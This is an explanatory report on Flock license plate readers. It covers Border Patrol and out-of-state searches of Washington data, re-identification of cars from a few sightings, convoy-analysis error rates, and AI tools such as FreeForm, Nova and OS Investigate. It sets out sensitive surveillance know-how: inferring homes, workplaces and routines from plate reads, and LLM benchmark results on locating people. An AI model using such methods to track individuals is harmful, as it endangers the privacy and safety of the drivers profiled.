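At least eight Washington agencies, including the police in Auburn, Lakewood, Wenatchee and Yakima, enabled direct sharing of their license plate data with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. This is the simplest case, since each agency's own sharing report or public web page listed the Border Patrol. It is unclear whether everyone involved understood the choice. The Arlington police's report listed the Border Patrol and the postal inspectors among hundreds of local departments nationwide, where an administrator could easily overlook them.

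In August 2025, a Colorado news outlet found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, had searched license plate records from cities that hadn't meant to share them with federal authorities. Flock then disclosed a pilot program with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations. The company said CBP had asked individual police departments to share data with it directly, and many had agreed. Flock admitted that it had "communicated poorly" and "inadvertently provided inaccurate information".

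Washington's records don't fit that account well. UWCHR had audit logs from 22 agencies, and the Border Patrol appears in 17 of them. Six of those 17 agencies had turned on direct sharing, ten had not, and the sharing report for the last, the Yakima County sheriff, was still pending. Dozens of Border Patrol users made thousands of searches between May and August 2025, most of them in July and August. Some gave reasons that suggest criminal cases, such as drug trafficking. Others wrote "immigration", or only "targeting".

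The news site 404 Media concluded that the Border Patrol's access was functionally the same as Flock's whole national network. National Lookup could be a less dramatic explanation. If the pilot put federal users in the same category as any police department, every city that had checked the box would have given them access without seeing their name. The five logs with no Border Patrol searches support this explanation, because an agency with a secret route into every network would presumably have appeared in those logs too, given that its searches typically ran across thousands of networks. But UWCHR couldn't see who had checked the box, so the question remains open. Under either explanation, the Border Patrol could search the data of cities that thought they were sharing it with other police departments.

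Flock's separate federal category should close this route if Flock labels every federal user correctly. It does not stop side-door searches, because a local officer with legitimate access runs them.

On May 23, 2025, a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office made two searches and gave the reason as "ICE", the initials of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The searches ran across 89 networks and appear in the logs of at least ten other agencies in the state, whose plate reads were searched though they had no part in the decision. Washington law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement, and UWCHR considers this almost certainly a violation. That reading is reasonable, although the logged reason doesn't show what ICE wanted to know.

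Other requests are harder to classify. Police in Kent ran searches for an "HSI assist" in January and July, and police in Richland ran an "HSI Investigation" across 82 networks. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) traditionally handles crimes such as trafficking and child exploitation, which local police may lawfully help with. But in 2025 the government reportedly diverted about 90 percent of HSI's investigators to deportation work, so a local officer who got a request from the agency that summer could not easily tell which kind of work it served. According to the blog DivestSPD, federal agents also emailed requests to mailing lists of officers in June 2025, and officers from several departments in western Washington ran the searches.

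Most side-door searches of Washington's reads came from outside the state. UWCHR found thousands of searches by agencies across the country that listed reasons such as "immigration" or "criminal alien". Many of the officers who ran them broke no law of their own state, since some states encourage police to help with immigration enforcement. Through the pool, they can use reads from Washington, which forbids its own police to help with it. A Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion also included reads from cameras in Yakima and Prosser through the pool.

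Restricting access to agencies within the state does much to prevent back-door and immigration-related searches. UWCHR found only three agencies with no sign of such searches: the police in Olympia and Mount Vernon, and the Kittitas County sheriff. It says all three appear to limit access to Washington agencies. But its table shows that Kittitas County's sharing report included out-of-state organizations and the postal inspectors, and UWCHR had only one month of the county's logs. Lynnwood's sharing report listed no outside or federal organizations, yet its log still contained immigration-related searches. The restriction excludes most of the people who might run such a search, but any agency with access can still run one for someone outside the state.

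California cities have had the same trouble since Flock changed its federal category, even though state law restricts sharing across state lines. A San Francisco police audit found that other agencies had searched the city's network on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies (Bradley, 2026, *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*). In Tiburon, a small town across the bay, the local newspaper checked the logs and found that federally linked searches continued after the town tightened its rules (Hessel, 2026, *Ark audit finds federally linked license-plate searches continue after Tiburon's safeguards*). "Federally linked" covers more than immigration, so some of these searches may have been proper.

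Tiburon's policy had required outside agencies to request access in writing. The newspaper asked the town who had approved the agencies that could search its cameras. A day later, the town revised the policy, dropping that requirement and the method for monthly audits. The timing suggests the town had not been following the rule, though it may also have decided the rule was unworkable with so many agencies on the network.

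### Flock before the West Virginia legislature

State lawmakers who want to regulate the pool have found it hard to get basic facts about it. A Flock representative testified before a West Virginia legislative committee in August 2026. Several members found some of the answers unsatisfactory and sent written questions about security, accuracy and data sharing. Culvyhouse (2026), in *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions*, reported in September that the company had sidestepped most of the questions. In October four members of the House committee called Flock back, according to the News and Sentinel's *House Republicans summon Flock Safety to hearings in November* (2026).

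Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, and Matt Fanto, its director of product security and privacy, appeared on November 9. Much of the hour and a half was about where the images go and who can access them. Haley said he was confident that the colleague who testified in August had been honest, and offered to "clarify the record". When Delegate Kayla Young asked how many customers the company had in the state, Haley first said "a relatively small number", then that he didn't know, and finally that it was around 10 or 11 (McElhinny, 2026, *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again*). He couldn't say how many cameras those customers had, but promised to find out.

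Flock owns the cameras and runs the servers, so it can produce such figures, and the lawmakers had been asking questions since August. A lawyer may well not have the figures to hand, though, and caution about misstating a number to a legislature is sensible. The number of customers also shows only how many agencies collect reads in West Virginia. To learn who can search those reads, the legislature would need each customer's sharing settings, including whether it had checked the box for National Lookup.

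## What linked sightings reveal about a person

A single read places a car on one road at one moment. Two reads of the same car also show how long it took to get from one place to the other. When towns pool their reads, an officer can learn things that no town could learn from its own cameras. Suppose a camera in one town records a car leaving at 7:40 every weekday morning, and a camera in the next town records it beside a hospital at 8:05. An officer who searches both towns' reads can find the commute and infer a likely workplace. Flock Safety's Multi-State Insights feature depends on this kind of pooling. It alerts police when cameras have detected a suspect vehicle in several states.

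### Home, work and routine

Cameras on public roads rarely see where a car parks, so an analyst has to infer its stops from the gaps between reads. In *City-Scale Holographic Traffic Flow Data based on Vehicular Trajectory Resampling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) infer that a car stopped if it took longer to get from one camera to the next than it would have at the slowest plausible driving speed. For cameras a mile apart and a minimum speed of 5 miles an hour, the limit is 12 minutes. A car that takes nine hours has probably parked nearby. If it does so every weekday, the driver probably works there, while a gap that lasts all night suggests that the driver lives there.

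How precisely plate reads locate a driver's home depends on how many cameras there are and where they are placed. A camera at the only entrance to a subdivision narrows the home to the houses inside, while two cameras at opposite ends of a city hardly narrow it at all. Police who have a plate number can usually get the owner's address from registration records anyway. The reads can also show where the driver works, when they come and go, and where they spend the night if it isn't the registered address.

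With phone records, an analyst can rank the places where the phone appears most. The top two are probably home and work, and the third may be a school or a shopping mall, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. This works less well with fixed cameras, because the camera that records a car most often may stand at a junction the driver passes on most trips.

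Software can also learn a driver's routine and detect when it changes. *Routine Pattern Discovery and Anomaly Detection in Individual Travel Behavior* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used four weeks of plate reads from Guangzhou, China. Its model learns typical patterns of time and place from all the drivers together, then describes each driver as a mixture of those patterns, so it can work even with few reads of a particular car. It then scores how well the driver's later reads fit the earlier ones. A poor fit could mean a new job, a move, or a car lent to a friend, and the score doesn't show which.

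A lack of reads can also be informative. If a camera on somebody's commute records nine passes out of ten, and each miss is independent, it would miss all ten passes of a working week only once in 10 billion weeks. In practice misses aren't independent, since a bike rack or dirt can hide the plate every time, but a week without reads still suggests that the car stayed at home or left town. The home town's records don't show which, though a national pool may show where the car went.

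The seven-day retention period that Flock now recommends would do more to hide weekly habits than to hide where somebody works. A week of reads is enough to show a weekday commute. But it includes only one Sunday, compared with at least four in thirty days, so it can't show whether a trip to a church was a habit or a single visit.

*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) tested how well 16 language models could draw conclusions about people in a simulated Allentown with about 125,000 residents and 74 plate readers. Each model made one attempt per task. Fifteen models fully solved a task that asked where a person worked, and nine fully solved one that asked where a person lived. Fifteen scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for finding where a car's trip began and ended. The models had phone and bank records as well as plate reads, so the results don't show what they could do with plate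 reads alone.

### How few sightings single out a car

Suppose 100,000 cars use a city's roads, and 1 percent of them pass any given camera in a given hour. One sighting of a car at a known place and hour narrows the candidates to about 1,000. A second narrows them to about 10, and a third usually leaves only the right car. This assumes the sightings are unrelated. Cars on the same highway pass the same cameras one after another, so consecutive reads rule out far fewer cars.

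Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues made this effect well known in 2013, using mobile phone records of 1.5 million people. Four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Tan et al. (2017) got almost the same figure for taxis, using 131 million location records. Matching is harder when times are less precise. In *There goes Wally* (2018), a study of 1.2 million phone users, 90 percent of traces had a unique match when times were accurate to five minutes, but only 60 percent when they were accurate to an hour.

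El Emam and colleagues objected that such figures come from small data sets. They estimated that in a data set of about 20 million people, four points would single out only about 1 percent. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested El Emam's method on real phone records. Using data on 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of a million people, but the true figure was about 70 percent. The method fails because it assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person. The paper's own model estimates that four points would single out 93 percent of 60 million people, though its lower bound was only 22 percent. De Montjoye was defending his own earlier finding, but the failed prediction is strong evidence against the objection.

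*Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces* (Gao, Sun and Cai, 2019) provides the closest evidence for plate readers. It analyzes a month of reads from Guangzhou, with 260 million reads of 14 million vehicles at 516 camera sites, or about 19 per vehicle. Five randomly chosen reads singled out about 90 percent of vehicles, even when the time of each was accurate only to half a day. Scattered reads identified vehicles better than consecutive ones.

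El Emam's concern about size applies here. Gao and colleagues compared each car with a sample of 100,000 vehicles, and more cars would share the same five reads among all 14 million. But police reads are accurate to the second, which makes such matches much rarer.

The phone studies tested whether removing names from a data set protects the people in it. Police reads contain the plate number, so an officer needs to single out a car by its movements only when the plate is unknown. Flock Safety's product page *Enhanced LPR* describes a Multi-Geo Search in which an investigator enters the times and places of several incidents and sees which vehicles were near more than one. The offender's car may be missing from a short list, however convincing the list looks. If the offender used a road without cameras, the only car listed could belong to somebody who happened to pass each place.

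Fixed cameras are also less revealing than phones for two other reasons. A phone usually has one user, while a family may share a car. The second reason is that cameras record a car only where it passes them. All five reads in the Guangzhou test came from the cameras' own records, but a neighbor who saw somebody at the dentist can use that knowledge only if the car passed a camera nearby.

Shorter retention does little to prevent this kind of identification. Gao and colleagues found that cars were about as easy to single out in two weeks of reads as in four. They tested only cars with more than 1,000 reads a month, so the result may not hold for cars that cameras seldom record. Replacing plates with random codes isn't enough either, because a few known sightings can link a code back to a car. A company whose contract lets it use "anonymized" records could therefore still identify cars in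 them.

Publishing only totals is safer. *A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* (2026) describes a system that keeps scrambled plate numbers for a limited time, such as a day, and uses them to calculate traffic flows, so it can release statistics without revealing anyone's route. Some researchers have claimed to recover individual routes from totals with up to 91 percent accuracy. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) finds no evidence that this result reflects a real leak. Most people's movements are mainly between home and work, so a reconstruction can score well while missing everything unusual about a person. Police can't use totals to find a suspect, but traffic planners can use them for much of their work.

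### Convoys and coincidences

Repeated reads can also link one car to another. In *convoy analysis*, an officer enters a plate and gets a list of vehicles that cameras often see near it. According to Government Technology's *Flock Safety Gives Users Expanded Vehicle Location Abilities*, Flock's version is meant for cases like car theft, where thieves may arrive in one car and leave in two, so the stolen car's plate could lead police to the car that brought them. The idea is older than AI. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, recalls that the National Security Agency used location data to find phones that were regularly near each other.

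Computer scientists have stricter and looser definitions of traveling together. *Discovery of Convoys in Trajectory Databases* (Jeung, Yiu and colleagues, 2010) defines a convoy as a group of objects that have traveled together for some time. *Discovering Traveling Companions using Autoencoders* (2020) contrasts a convoy, whose members stay close for several consecutive observations, with a "swarm", whose members only have to be close on enough occasions, consecutive or not. Two cars that pass the same camera together on three separate mornings could be a swarm even if they never made a trip together.

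In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, Stanley (2025) of the ACLU complains that the public knows nothing about the error rates of Flock's pattern-finding tools. A simple calculation shows why they matter. Suppose two strangers pass one camera during the same hour every morning and the same hour every evening, for 14 working days. That gives 28 chances to coincide. If the search counts cars as together when they pass within two minutes of each other, either way, the window is 4 minutes out of 60:

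- expected coincidences: 28 × 4/60 ≈ 1.9
- chance of none, one or two: 0.145 + 0.290 + 0.279 ≈ 0.71
- **chance of three or more: about 29 percent**

The calculation ignores the edges of the hour, where part of the window falls outside it, but correcting for that lowers the result only to 28 percent. The more important assumption is that each driver passes at a random minute, independently of the day before. Real commuters have habits, so two people who both leave at 7:40 may coincide almost daily, while two who leave 20 minutes apart hardly ever will.

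If 500 other cars kept the same hours as the target, about 143 of them would coincide with it at least three times. Requiring six coincidences would cut the list to about five cars, but it would also drop an accomplice who drove alongside the stolen car only once, which is the case Flock's tool is supposed to solve.

Extra cameras don't necessarily make the evidence stronger. Suppose the commuters pass three cameras in a row on the same road. Two cars close together at the first will probably still be close at the third, so one coincidence produces three joint sightings. The chance of at least one coincidence in 28 trips is 86 percent. A tool that counted sightings instead of trips could therefore flag most of the regular commuters on that road. Joint sightings on different roads, or at three in the morning, are much better evidence, because few strangers would share them.

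The language models in the Allentown simulation also struggled to work out who was with whom. No model scored above 0.5 when Semenov and Dorofeev asked who had traveled together, or above 0.28 when they asked who had been within 75 meters of a person for 15 minutes. AI can still make lists of people who may have been together or nearby much easier to request. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* describes a ready-made prompt for seeking witnesses among the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood.

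### When snapshots become a track

Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) distinguishes the company's separate reads from continuous tracking, partly because its cameras cover only a small fraction of a city's roads. The paper also contrasts these sparse reads with the roughly 101 location points a day in *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about phone records.

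Those numbers aren't directly comparable. A phone on a bedside table can produce many points in the same place, while a parked car produces no reads, so ten reads may show more movement than 100 phone points. Reads are also more exact. A read places the car within meters of a known spot, while the phone records that Farzanehfar and colleagues used were accurate to about a square kilometer. But phone records also cover places cars can't go, and they show how long a person stays.

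Cameras on a small share of roads can record a large share of trips. Flock recommends placing cameras at major entrances and exits. If a town has four roads in and a camera on each, the cameras record almost every car that enters or leaves, even though most of the town's streets have no camera.

In the Chinese city of Xuancheng, readers at 97 percent of intersections produced 4 million reads a day from about 80,000 vehicles, or about 50 per vehicle. Wang and colleagues used them to reconstruct a month of continuous routes. They also showed that a city can have cameras at only some intersections, as long as a car has only one way to get from one camera to the next without passing another. Errors still matter in a dense network. *VisionTraj* (2023) warns that a reconstructed route can be badly wrong when software attributes another car's picture to a vehicle.

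*A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* says that scattered readers can miss substantial parts of a car's path, so they show local traffic flows but not whole trips. Flock's distinction is technically sound for sparse networks like these, as long as the question is which streets a driver took.

For questions about a driver's routine, the distinction stops mattering at a far lower density of reads. A camera near home and another near work, each passed twice a day, produce four reads a day. Within a week or two, those reads would show both neighborhoods and the driver's usual working hours. Americans' cars average two or three Flock reads a day, going by the company's national total, so many regular commuters in towns with cameras probably exceed four already. Fifty reads a day were enough to rebuild routes in Xuancheng, but fewer might be enough if the cameras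 were in the right places.

Flock has a stronger case when it says that its cameras record vehicles and not people. A read of a rear plate doesn't show who was driving, and no number of reads can settle that for a car that two people use equally. But when a car has one regular driver, its routine is evidence of who is driving. If it reaches the same hospital at the same time every weekday, the driver is probably the person who works there.

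## AI search: from plates to descriptions, patterns and names

An officer with a plate number can already learn a good deal about whoever drives the car. Newer AI tools let officers start with less, such as a stranger's clothes or a way of driving, and some add names, addresses and relatives to the results. The table lists the main kinds of search, roughly in order of power.

| Search | What the officer starts with | What comes back |
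|---|---|---|
| Plate lookup | All or part of a plate number | Times and places where cameras read the plate |
| Vehicle description | A make, a color or a feature such as a roof rack | Pictures of vehicles that fit, with their plates |
| Free-text search for people | A description of somebody's appearance | Video of people who seem to fit |
| Pattern search | A place, a period and a behavior | Vehicles or people whose movements fit |
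| Identity lookup | A plate or a name | The likely owner, with addresses, relatives and other records |
| AI agent | A request in ordinary words | Combined results from several of these searches |

### Vehicles, with and without a plate

An officer who looks up a full plate number normally has a reason to be interested in that car, and the results cover only that car. A search by description covers more cars, because many share a make and color. In the Brown University case, Providence police had to pick one gray Nissan out of a month of reads.

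In 2026, WIRED reconstructed part of Flock's ordinary search software from the code that officers' browsers download. The software has tools for searching by a vehicle's type, color and features, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. A fixed list of features covers only what its designers thought to include, so in February 2025 Flock introduced FreeForm, a *free-text search* that accepts a description in ordinary words. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) presented FreeForm only as a way to find vehicles, such as a "white F-150 with a ladder in the back".

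An operator at the Elk Grove police department says in a testimonial on Flock's website that finding the right car could mean looking through 6,000 results, while FreeForm might show three. That saves a lot of time, but if the right car isn't among the three, the operator may never see it.

### How words find a picture

Flock doesn't name the method behind FreeForm on its product page. The usual method for searching pictures with words, which OpenAI's CLIP model made popular in 2021, uses two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. Developers train them together on millions of pictures with captions. Each network turns its input into a list of several hundred numbers, called an *embedding*. Training adjusts both networks until a picture's embedding is similar to that of its own caption and different from those of unrelated captions.

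A camera system can compute an embedding for each picture as it arrives and store it. When an officer types "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed", the system computes an embedding for those words and compares it with the stored ones, usually with this formula:

**similarity = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)**

Here *t* is the embedding of the text and *v* is the embedding of a picture. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system shows the officer the pictures with the highest scores. Nobody has to label a picture "dog" in advance, so officers can search for things that the designers never thought of.

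The formula only ranks pictures, so if no red pickup with a dog passed a camera, another picture will still come first, perhaps one of a red pickup with a dark toolbox. Designers can set a minimum score, but, as with the confidence scores for plate reads, a high minimum will also hide some correct results. Models of this kind also tend to mix up which color belongs to which item, so a search for black shorts and white shoes may return someone in white shorts and black shoes.

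Officers can correct the ranking with a feature called Smart Sort. Langley (2025), in *Amplified Intelligence*, writes that officers give a thumbs up or thumbs down to the first dozen pictures, which can cut 10,000 results to a few hundred. In one test, it cut thousands of possible vehicles to 169. A system can re-rank results this way by moving the search toward the embeddings of the approved pictures and away from those of the rejected ones. This helps only if the officer knows what to look for, since approving the wrong kind of truck will bring up more of them.

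Flock's software warns officers that the AI can make mistakes, but TechRadar points out that the warning doesn't help them judge how inaccurate a particular set of results is.

### Searching for people

FreeForm now finds people as well as vehicles. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives the example "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". The tool searches video cameras for people, and both video cameras and plate readers for vehicles. If the owners have turned sharing on, a search can include cameras belonging to other police agencies, campuses, businesses and neighboring properties.

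The company says the tool doesn't use facial recognition. This is a real limit, since an officer can't identify someone from a description alone. But the officer can follow the same shirt and hat from one camera to the next, and if the person wearing them gets into a car, a plate reader may record its number.

Police have used the feature at least hundreds of times to look for people, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. The logged searches include "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard". Another was for a person in an orange vest and a construction hat, a description that would match almost anyone working on a building site. Searches for people usually cover fewer cameras than searches for vehicles, though some have covered many hundreds.

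Some of the searches included race or signs of political affiliation. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes one for a "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair, black shorts". Police routinely include race in descriptions of suspects, so this search may have been part of an ordinary investigation. Similarly, the wording of a search for a campaign shirt doesn't show by itself whether police were looking for one suspect who wore it or for the candidate's supporters.

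The searches are harder to reconcile with Flock's own rules. The company denies that anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality, and WIRED found that the software blocks some such terms. Banning the word "white" would also block searches for white cars, but software that interprets whole sentences should be able to distinguish a search for a white woman from one for a white truck.

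But a log entry doesn't prove that an officer got results. HaveIBeenFlocked, the website that collects audit logs, has a report on FreeForm searches that Flock's moderation software flagged as possibly problematic. Blocking words has limits even when it works, because a search for a headscarf, for example, could pick out mostly Muslim women without mentioning religion.

Officers can use these tools before any crime is reported, and they can leave a search running. The software that WIRED reconstructed includes an "AI-powered watch list". An officer marks part of a city, and the system monitors the video cameras there until someone appears who fits a description, such as "person wearing scrubs". Near a hospital, that description would presumably trigger frequent alerts.

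Police have also used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. Corvin (2026) reports on 1,200 logs of such searches in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology calls the people search "a classic bait-and-switch", because towns thought they were buying a tool to catch stolen cars and find missing children. The complaint is weaker for towns that own only plate readers, since the people search needs video. Flock sells separate video cameras, called Condor, which can zoom in on people automatically.

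That protection may not last, because Flock announced in June 2025 that all its plate readers would soon be able to stream live video after a free, optional software update. 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says Its ALPRs Don't Do Video* contrasts this announcement with the chief executive's later denial that the readers do video. If Flock turns plate readers into video cameras, a town could gain cameras that can be used to search for people, without buying new equipment.

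### Searching for behavior

A *pattern search* looks for vehicles that behaved in a specified way. Flock introduced several such tools alongside FreeForm in February 2025. One of them, Plate Swap Insights, finds plates that cameras have recorded on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days. Thieves put stolen plates on other cars to avoid detection, so a match is good evidence of an offense, but a misread plate can also produce one.

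Crossing a state line is much weaker evidence, since millions of people do it for ordinary reasons. Stanley of the ACLU argues that tools like Multi-State Insights, which alerts police to "suspect vehicles" seen in several states, create suspicion where there was none. He is right if the software flags a vehicle because of its travels, but if police have already linked the vehicle to a crime, the alert follows an existing suspicion. It is unclear from Flock's announcement which of these makes a vehicle "suspect".

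Some uses of the same data do not single anyone out. Hotlist Hotspot Insights, another of the 2025 tools, shows where cameras most often detect wanted plates, so a department can decide where to send patrols.

### Nova and the step from a plate to a name

These searches don't have to produce a name, but an *identity lookup* connects a plate or vehicle to a person through registration, police or commercial records. Police could always ask a state's motor vehicle department who owns a car. Flock's Nova, launched in February 2025, brings many more records into one place.

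Nova can connect to a department's case files, jail records and computer-aided dispatch system, which logs 911 calls and the officers sent to them. Departments can also share case files and dispatch records under what Flock Safety (2025) called "a simple opt-in agreement". An officer can therefore search another city's police records for a person, as well as its plate reads for a car.

The company described the product more bluntly in private. In May 2025, 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* quoted a recording of an internal meeting at which an employee said police would be able to "jump from LPR [license plate reader] to person" and then find people connected to that person by marriage or gang affiliation. According to an internal message, Nova supported 20 data sources, which each agency could turn on or off. Some police departments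 were already using it in an early access program.

Employees also discussed using records that hackers had stolen from the parking app ParkMobile in a 2021 breach. These would have been useful because a parking app's records can connect a plate to a customer's contact details. One employee wrote to colleagues that they were "pretty horrified", because buying stolen data could encourage more theft. The employee asked whether data stolen from Flock should then become standard in everyone else's systems.

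Flock dropped the idea a little over a week after the first report. According to 404 Media's *Flock Decides Not to Use Hacked Data in People Search Tool*, an executive told staff that investigators had asked for breached data to help solve crimes such as child exploitation and human trafficking, and that the company had decided not to use it after a policy review.

On the same day, Flock Safety's *Correcting the Record* (2025) accused the earlier reporting of using "dubious sources", including rumors and internal discussions. Yet the post confirms that Flock had considered using breached data and says some of the agencies testing Nova already used such data. Flock may well have been following its normal review process, as it says, but it made the decision after staff objections and press coverage, so outsiders can't tell what it would have decided without them.

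Flock says only that it will not itself supply data from breaches. The post doesn't say whether a department that already has breached data may connect it to Nova.

Flock Safety compares Nova to an assistant who knows where everything is in a department's filing room. The comparison fits case files and jail records, but by the company's own account Nova also supplies public records, material from the open internet and plate reads, and can add other agencies' files. This gives a small police department much more information to search than it had before.

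Nova queries most sources when an officer asks a question, which reduces the need to store copies. Flock says this lowers the risk of relying on outdated information. Querying the source avoids old copies, but the officer can still get a record that another agency has failed to update, like the stale stolen-car reports in Los Angeles and Oak Park.

The clearest example of Nova's value to police comes from Baldwin County, Georgia. Langley says Nova's AI tools helped the sheriff's office connect one gas station theft to five cold cases. Finding such links by hand can take days. Police can also find them without searching the movements of uninvolved drivers.

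### From Night Shift to OS Investigate

An AI agent can carry out all these searches and use the results of one to decide on the next. Flock announced such an agent in August 2025 as part of Flock Intelligence, a set of AI products that privacy advocates called "abominable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). The company named the agent Night Shift because it could work on a case while the detective slept.

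Langley described how Night Shift might be used against thieves who carry stolen goods across the Bay Bridge from San Francisco to Oakland each night. A detective who has already documented the pattern would describe it to the software, which would find vehicles that fit, run further searches on them, and have a list of leads ready for the next shift.

Langley went further at a police chiefs' conference later that year. *Up close*, an article by Perry that Flock sponsored, reports his example of a series of armored truck robberies. The software would search every camera in the city for cars tailing the trucks, check police records for prior arrests and notify somebody in under a minute. It could also build hotlists automatically. If officers acted on those lists as they act on ordinary alerts, a mistaken inference about who was following a truck could lead to a stop.

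In August 2026, WIRED described the tool, by then renamed OS Investigate, in much more detail. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* explains that reporters found its code in files exposed through Flock's login pages. They and an independent security researcher known as Buchodi built a mock-up of the interface without access to the working product.

*This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate* (Kresak, 2026) reports that the code listed 45 tools the AI could use. These tools give it access to plate reads, arrest records, case files and dispatch logs, among other sources. The system can also use ballistics results and commercial identity databases, and link relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a plate.

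Officers can type their own requests or choose from 69 prewritten prompts. WIRED counted 19 prompts about patterns and 14 that need no plate, name or physical description. Officers can edit every prompt, so these counts cover only what Flock suggested to its testers, not everything they could ask. Engadget reports that an officer can also draw an area on a map and search it for people who fit a physical description.

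With one prompt, an officer can search for "witnesses based on vehicles most seen in" a chosen neighborhood. The officer enters the neighborhood, the hours of the day and a period, which defaults to 14 days. The system has to count each vehicle's reads in that area and rank the vehicles by that count. It leaves out buses, semi-trucks, trailers and business vans, so mostly private cars remain. It can then look up the owners and their addresses and relatives.

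The prompt doesn't require a crime or its date. Suppose a shooting happened at six on a Tuesday evening, and the officer chooses the hours from five to seven. A resident who drives home past one camera during those hours every weekday will have 10 reads in 14 days. Someone who came only on the evening of the shooting and passed the same camera on the way in and out will have two. The resident would still rank far higher if they were away that Tuesday.

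A ranking like this could still help detectives find people who know the area and might have noticed something unusual. But to find people who were there during the shooting, it would be simpler to search the reads from that hour. The prompt also covers 14 days, while Flock recommends keeping reads for seven, so a city that followed the recommendation would have reads for only half that period.

Another prompt asks the software to find everyone with at least three arrests within two years, map their home addresses, and produce a "workup", or detailed profile, of three of them. The search starts from police records and needs no camera, though plate reads could show where the three people go. An arrest isn't a conviction, and the prompt doesn't start from any new offense. If the officer doesn't choose the three people, the software must, and that choice determines whom police examine closely.

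OS Investigate also ranks a driver's "associates" by how often their vehicles appear at the same camera. As with convoy analysis, strangers who commute at the same time can rank high, and the label "associates" wrongly implies that they know the driver.

WIRED's evidence is limited because it comes from browser code, which shows the buttons and prompts an officer would see but not how Flock's servers handle a request. The files did not include the instructions Flock gives the AI model or the checks its servers apply. The servers could reject a request that the interface appears to allow. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports that the interface asks for a reason for each search but doesn't seem to require any particular length or detail.

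Flock did not dispute the features that WIRED described. A spokesperson said the product was in development with a small group of police partners and might change before a wider release. Flock Safety's *Meet the AI platform built to move public safety faster* also says its AI platform is in limited early access, with independent research partners and legal review.

The spokesperson also said that OS Investigate is separate from Flock's plate readers and helps investigators use information their agencies can already access. The products are sold separately, but OS Investigate depends partly on the cameras' reads. Agencies may already have access to each source, but combining the sources used to take so much work that it was impractical to build a file on everyone who drove through a neighborhood.

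### Axon and Motorola

Flock's rivals want to connect the same kinds of records. Axon is linking its plate-reading cameras to a platform for monitoring police operations in real time, according to The Next Web. Its separate AI product, Draft One, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and writes a first draft of the police report in about five minutes. In 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, a Texas sheriff's official said deputies must edit the draft, fill in missing details and sign it.

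Draft One describes an incident that police have already attended, while OS Investigate can look for people nobody has reported. Errors in Draft One's reports could still affect those searches. Forbes has reported that Axon's AI tools sometimes introduce errors. If an officer misses one, it becomes part of a case file, and an AI agent could later treat it as fact when looking for suspects.

Motorola Solutions owns both a police database of plate reads and DRN's commercial one, which together hold much of the data a similar agent would need. DRN's records might suit pattern searches better in one respect, because its cars scan parked vehicles, including outside people's homes, while Flock's roadside cameras mostly record vehicles in motion. Much less is public about Axon's and Motorola's search tools than about Flock's, so the two companies may already be closer to OS Investigate than these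 products suggest.

### When a search starts from behavior

Police often search before they have a suspect. The Providence detectives didn't know whose Nissan they were looking for, but they knew that a crime had happened and that the car was probably involved. They could rule out other cars by checking them against the facts of the case. A search for suspicious behavior may not start from a known crime, in which case the officer has no such facts to check the results against.

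The number of innocent people in the results also grows with the number of drivers. One OS Investigate prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Suppose 30,000 cars pass a shopping district's cameras in that time, including 10 that belong to shoplifters. If 1 in 50 ordinary drivers and all the shoplifters visit at least three shops, the search would return about 600 ordinary drivers' cars and the shoplifters' 10, so only about 1 car in 61 would be a shoplifter's.

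A stricter search would be more accurate. If only 1 ordinary driver in 1,000 visited five shops, while six of the thieves did, the list would shrink to about 36 cars, and 1 in 6 would belong to a thief. But most of the drivers listed would still be innocent, and the search would miss the other four thieves.

Before AI agents, the work would have discouraged an officer from pursuing the longer list. At five minutes per identity lookup, 610 cars would take about 51 hours. An agent could look them all up in response to one request and, because about 600 people went shopping, the department would have their names and addresses.

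Stanley asks whether any pattern of movement is typical of criminals without being typical of far more innocent people. Some patterns probably are, such as one plate appearing on two different cars. Langley's Bay Bridge case is also a reasonable use, because the detective starts with known thefts and has already seen how the thieves travel. Buchodi, who helped reconstruct OS Investigate, thinks it could flag many innocent activities but might also be quite useful to investigators. A serving officer told WIRED that the witness search made him "slightly uncomfortable", but that police need every tool available.

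An officer's wording could make weak patterns look stronger. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, told WIRED that asking an AI whether it sees any criminal patterns will produce a different answer from telling it to find some. The second request assumes that a pattern exists. Language models tend to answer as if such assumptions were true, and in a month of plate reads, some group of cars will always have appeared at the same places and times more often than the rest.

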